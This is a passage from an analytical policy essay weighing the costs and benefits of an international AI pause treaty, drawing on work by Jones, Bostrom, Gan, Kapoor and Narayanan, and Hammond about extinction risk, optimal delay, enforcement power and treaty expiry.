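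Jones then considers a single gamble in which society either adopts AI and takes the whole risk at once or never adopts it. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking. Jones uses γ to measure how fast extra income loses its value, and γ equals 1 for log utility.

| γ | AI brings 10 percent growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent |
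| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent |

For anyone who doubts log utility, the accelerationist case depends much more on cures than on wealth. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to about 7 percent when γ is 2, because a very rich person gains little from more money, while longer life doesn't lose its value in this way.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations makes people more cautious if AI brings no medical gains, since they have more to lose. If AI does bring medical gains, it can make a risk of up to about 90 percent acceptable, because every later generation would also live longer. But that result compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. A treaty that delayed AI by two years would mean losing two years of those benefits, and later generations would still get almost all of them. Jones says it may be best to wait if the risk can be lowered first.

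Two later papers support spending heavily on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, found that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified in most of the cases he examined, even when he ignored future generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that reducing the risk of extinction is worth paying for even if the risk is low. Neither paper shows that a treaty is the best way to spend the money.

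### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, has made the most detailed case against long delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Doing nothing isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day. He considers only the interests of people alive today.

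His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would let them live about 1,400 more years with the health of a 20-year-old. Launching it would then raise life expectancy if its chance of killing everyone is below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 is about 40.

This number is a poor guide to policy. In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk can also mean the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the model would favour a launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of humanity, provided the survivors lived long enough. Few people would accept that. Like Jones's gamble, the calculation also compares launching now with never launching, which is not the choice a temporary treaty presents.

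Bostrom's next model does address delay. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r. The best time to wait is

(1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression inside the brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. With his death rates, the formula gives these waiting times:

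| Starting risk | Risk falls 10 percent a year | Risk falls 50 percent a year | Risk falls 90 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20 percent | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50 percent | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Very fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress can make waiting pointless.

Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, he assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent, or about 205 million deaths a year. The actual rate is about 0.73 percent, because most people are young and unlikely to die soon. With a realistic rate, the best delay for a 5 percent risk that halves every year is a little over two years instead of seven months. His model therefore supports longer pauses than he suggests, at least when the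 delay is too short for the population to age much.

Bostrom then considers what happens if safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. In that case, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan is closer to a conditional treaty than to MIRI's immediate ban. But a treaty triggered by automated AI research might stop developers before they had built the system he wants researchers to examine.

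Bostrom also thinks people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Olle Häggström, who is 58, strongly disagrees with his conclusions. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote the calculation as vague support for acceleration. Bostrom says in the paper that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

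### What the extra time would buy

All these calculations depend on how much safer AI would become during a delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and building stronger models. In this model, slowing down without doing more safety research can increase the danger, because existing models remain in use for longer and each advance is still as risky as before.

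In one of Gan's policies, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development plan about a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the plan takes an eighth of it rather than half, and the rest still goes to safety research. The chance of catastrophe under this policy is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. That reduction is far larger than any break-even figure in the first table.

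Under the policy, customers get no AI services for the first two years and lose 13 percent of the services' value over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, another version of the policy needs only seven and a half months of safety work at the start, and customers lose about 4 percent over five years.

These numbers, including the 75 percent, are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the main scenario assumes, no policy can keep the danger below Gan's monthly limit without delaying AI by more than a year. Governments would then have to accept either more danger or a longer delay, and a longer delay gives people more reason to fear that it will become permanent.

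### How restrictions grow

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limits on AI tend to escalate. If restricting the best models keeps dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands for only a few months, a government that wants more time has to restrict more. It might move from testing models before release to licensing them, then ban some open-weight models, and eventually control what researchers can publish. AI won't be the last technology with dangerous uses, so these new powers could become permanent.

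They don't think every restriction starts this process, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest step. But they want people who favour stronger measures to state their limits, such as whether governments would have to approve every new model or could stop AI researchers from moving abroad.

Kapoor and Narayanan give two examples of overreach. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information about bomb-making on the internet. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

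In both cases, though, the restrictions weakened. The bomb-making law that Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime, and courts and the executive branch rolled back the encryption controls. These examples show that a frightened government may ask for too much, but they are also evidence that it doesn't always keep the powers it gets. Dynamite is the essay's better precedent for permanence, because terrorist attacks with it helped expand FBI surveillance and Americans accepted the expansion.

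Restrictions under a treaty could be harder to undo than encryption controls were. An American court could strike down an American rule but couldn't release China from its obligations, and a president who wanted to end the restrictions might have to persuade Beijing first. But the questions Kapoor and Narayanan ask can be answered in a treaty's text. Their argument is much stronger against MIRI's draft, which limits research, than against the Observatory's original proposal.

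### The power needed to enforce a treaty

Some critics worry less about the restrictions themselves than about the power given to those who enforce them. The AI Daily Brief reports that Adam Thierer, who writes about technology policy, called the request for what he saw as a global AI gatekeeper "a very troubling development". The newsletter itself warns that governments don't return power once they have it, but says the risk may be worth taking because only governments can arrange international cooperation. Bostrom worries that a strong apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism.

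Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. A government could use its register of chips to find out what its opponents were computing, or call a critic's research dangerous and ban it. The leading powers could also use sanctions against countries outside the agreement for reasons unrelated to AI.

The authority needed to enforce a treaty depends on what inspectors have to monitor. A few hundred large data centres are hard to hide, and most belong to big companies. Inspectors could monitor them without looking at anyone's private computer, and governments could leave enforcement to their own courts. But training keeps getting cheaper, so the longer a treaty lasts, the more chips or research it has to cover. A ban lasting decades would therefore need far more authority than a six-month halt, and would carry a greater risk of authoritarian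 control.

A limited mandate could reduce the danger further. The treaty could confine inspectors to large data centres, forbid governments from using the inspectors' findings for other purposes, and let developers appeal to an independent court. One body could measure what AI can do and another could decide whether to restrict it, so that neither could extend its powers alone. These limits would work best in countries where courts can already overrule the government. An authoritarian state could ignore them at home while meeting all its obligations to other members.

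### Ball and Hammond

Dean Ball says that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown in which AI still advances much faster than it does today. Samuel Hammond, who also writes on AI policy, expected fully automated AI research to bring a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours. Such leaps had taken three to six months. If companies agreed to limit themselves to one a month, AI would still advance three to six times as fast as before.

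This is a good answer to the worry that pacing means stagnation, but delay can still do harm. If AI would have found a cure in March without the agreement but finds it in November with it, a dying patient has to wait eight months longer, however fast progress looks by today's standards.

People could also keep using existing AI during a slowdown, as even MIRI's draft allows. Doctors could consult current models and drug companies could use them to search for new compounds, so people would lose only the further benefits of stronger models. In the break-even calculation, this lowers the share of deaths that more advanced AI would have prevented.

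Hammond answers the worry about liberty more directly. In a post reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he argues that liberalism began when people jointly gave power to a higher authority so that they would not kill one another. He thinks uncoordinated acceleration could destroy liberal societies by concentrating power in a few hands, spreading weapons of mass destruction or letting AI escape human control. No law explicitly stops a company from running automated AI research indefinitely and releasing the result.

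People who accept Hammond's forecast have good reason to fear unlimited acceleration more than limited regulation. He extrapolated from past releases to about one new frontier model a day by January 2027, though he suspected companies would keep the models private. Someone who expects slower progress can reject his comparison. Critics can also object to his appeal to Hobbes, since Hobbes's sovereign had almost unlimited power and his subjects had no right to take it back.

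Hammond proposes something much milder than a world authority. He wants American companies to form a consortium under the Defense Production Act, a law that can protect some agreements between companies from antitrust claims. They would share safety practices, pay for independent evaluations and follow agreed rules for coordinated delays. He leaves China until later. So his argument supports having some way to slow AI down, but it doesn't show that this should be a treaty.

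### Making the end of a treaty credible

Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, promised accelerationist followers a fight against a permanent pause and "endless unachievable gates", according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Such promises show what some supporters want, but they can't bind governments. Within weeks of the statement, Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development outright, and his letter gave no end date.

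Bostrom explains how a pause could continue even if nobody intended it to be permanent. He compares it to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. On each launch date, leaders may decide to wait a little longer, since most of them will be neither very old nor very ill and so can wait. Competition would normally end this procrastination, but an effective global treaty would remove the competition.

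An expiry date changes what happens when leaders can't agree. Suppose the United States and China each have a 90 percent chance of supporting the restrictions in any year, independently of each other and of previous years. If the restrictions lapse unless both countries renew them annually, the chance that they survive ten renewals is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12 percent. If they continue until both agree to lift them, the chance that they are still in force after ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. Real governments don't change their minds at random, but the same opinions can still produce very different results under different rules.

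A promise to let restrictions lapse is therefore more believable than a promise to lift them. But the restrictions could then end too early, if one government blocks renewal while AI is still unsafe. MIRI's open-ended restrictions would avoid that danger. The argument for them is that extinction would be irreversible, whereas an excessive delay usually wouldn't be. This argument is strong for people who give much weight to future generations. It is weaker for those who would die during the delay, and it fails if the enforcers become too powerful for anyone to remove.

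Negotiators could reduce both dangers by combining a short term with tests for ending the restrictions early. In another of Bostrom's models, leaders test a system repeatedly, launching sooner when it passes and waiting when it fails, which works better than choosing a date in advance. Negotiators would have to write the tests before the trigger, and at least some experts would have to believe a real system could pass them. A requirement to prove that a model could never cause harm would amount to a permanent ban. Bostrom admits that sensible criteria may be hard to specify precisely.

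A joint suspension is easier to end than a general prohibition. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were about equally advanced in AI, they could both stop large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirmed that their biggest AI data centres were idle. Allowing those centres to keep serving customers would be harder to check, but it would preserve more of AI's benefits and leave companies with the money and staff to press for an end to the restrictions.

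The treaty's expiry would not by itself repeal the laws members had passed to carry it out. A government could keep its chip register and its power to license models long after the treaty ended. Those laws would therefore need expiry dates too, and legislators would have to include them from the start, before officials came to depend on the powers.
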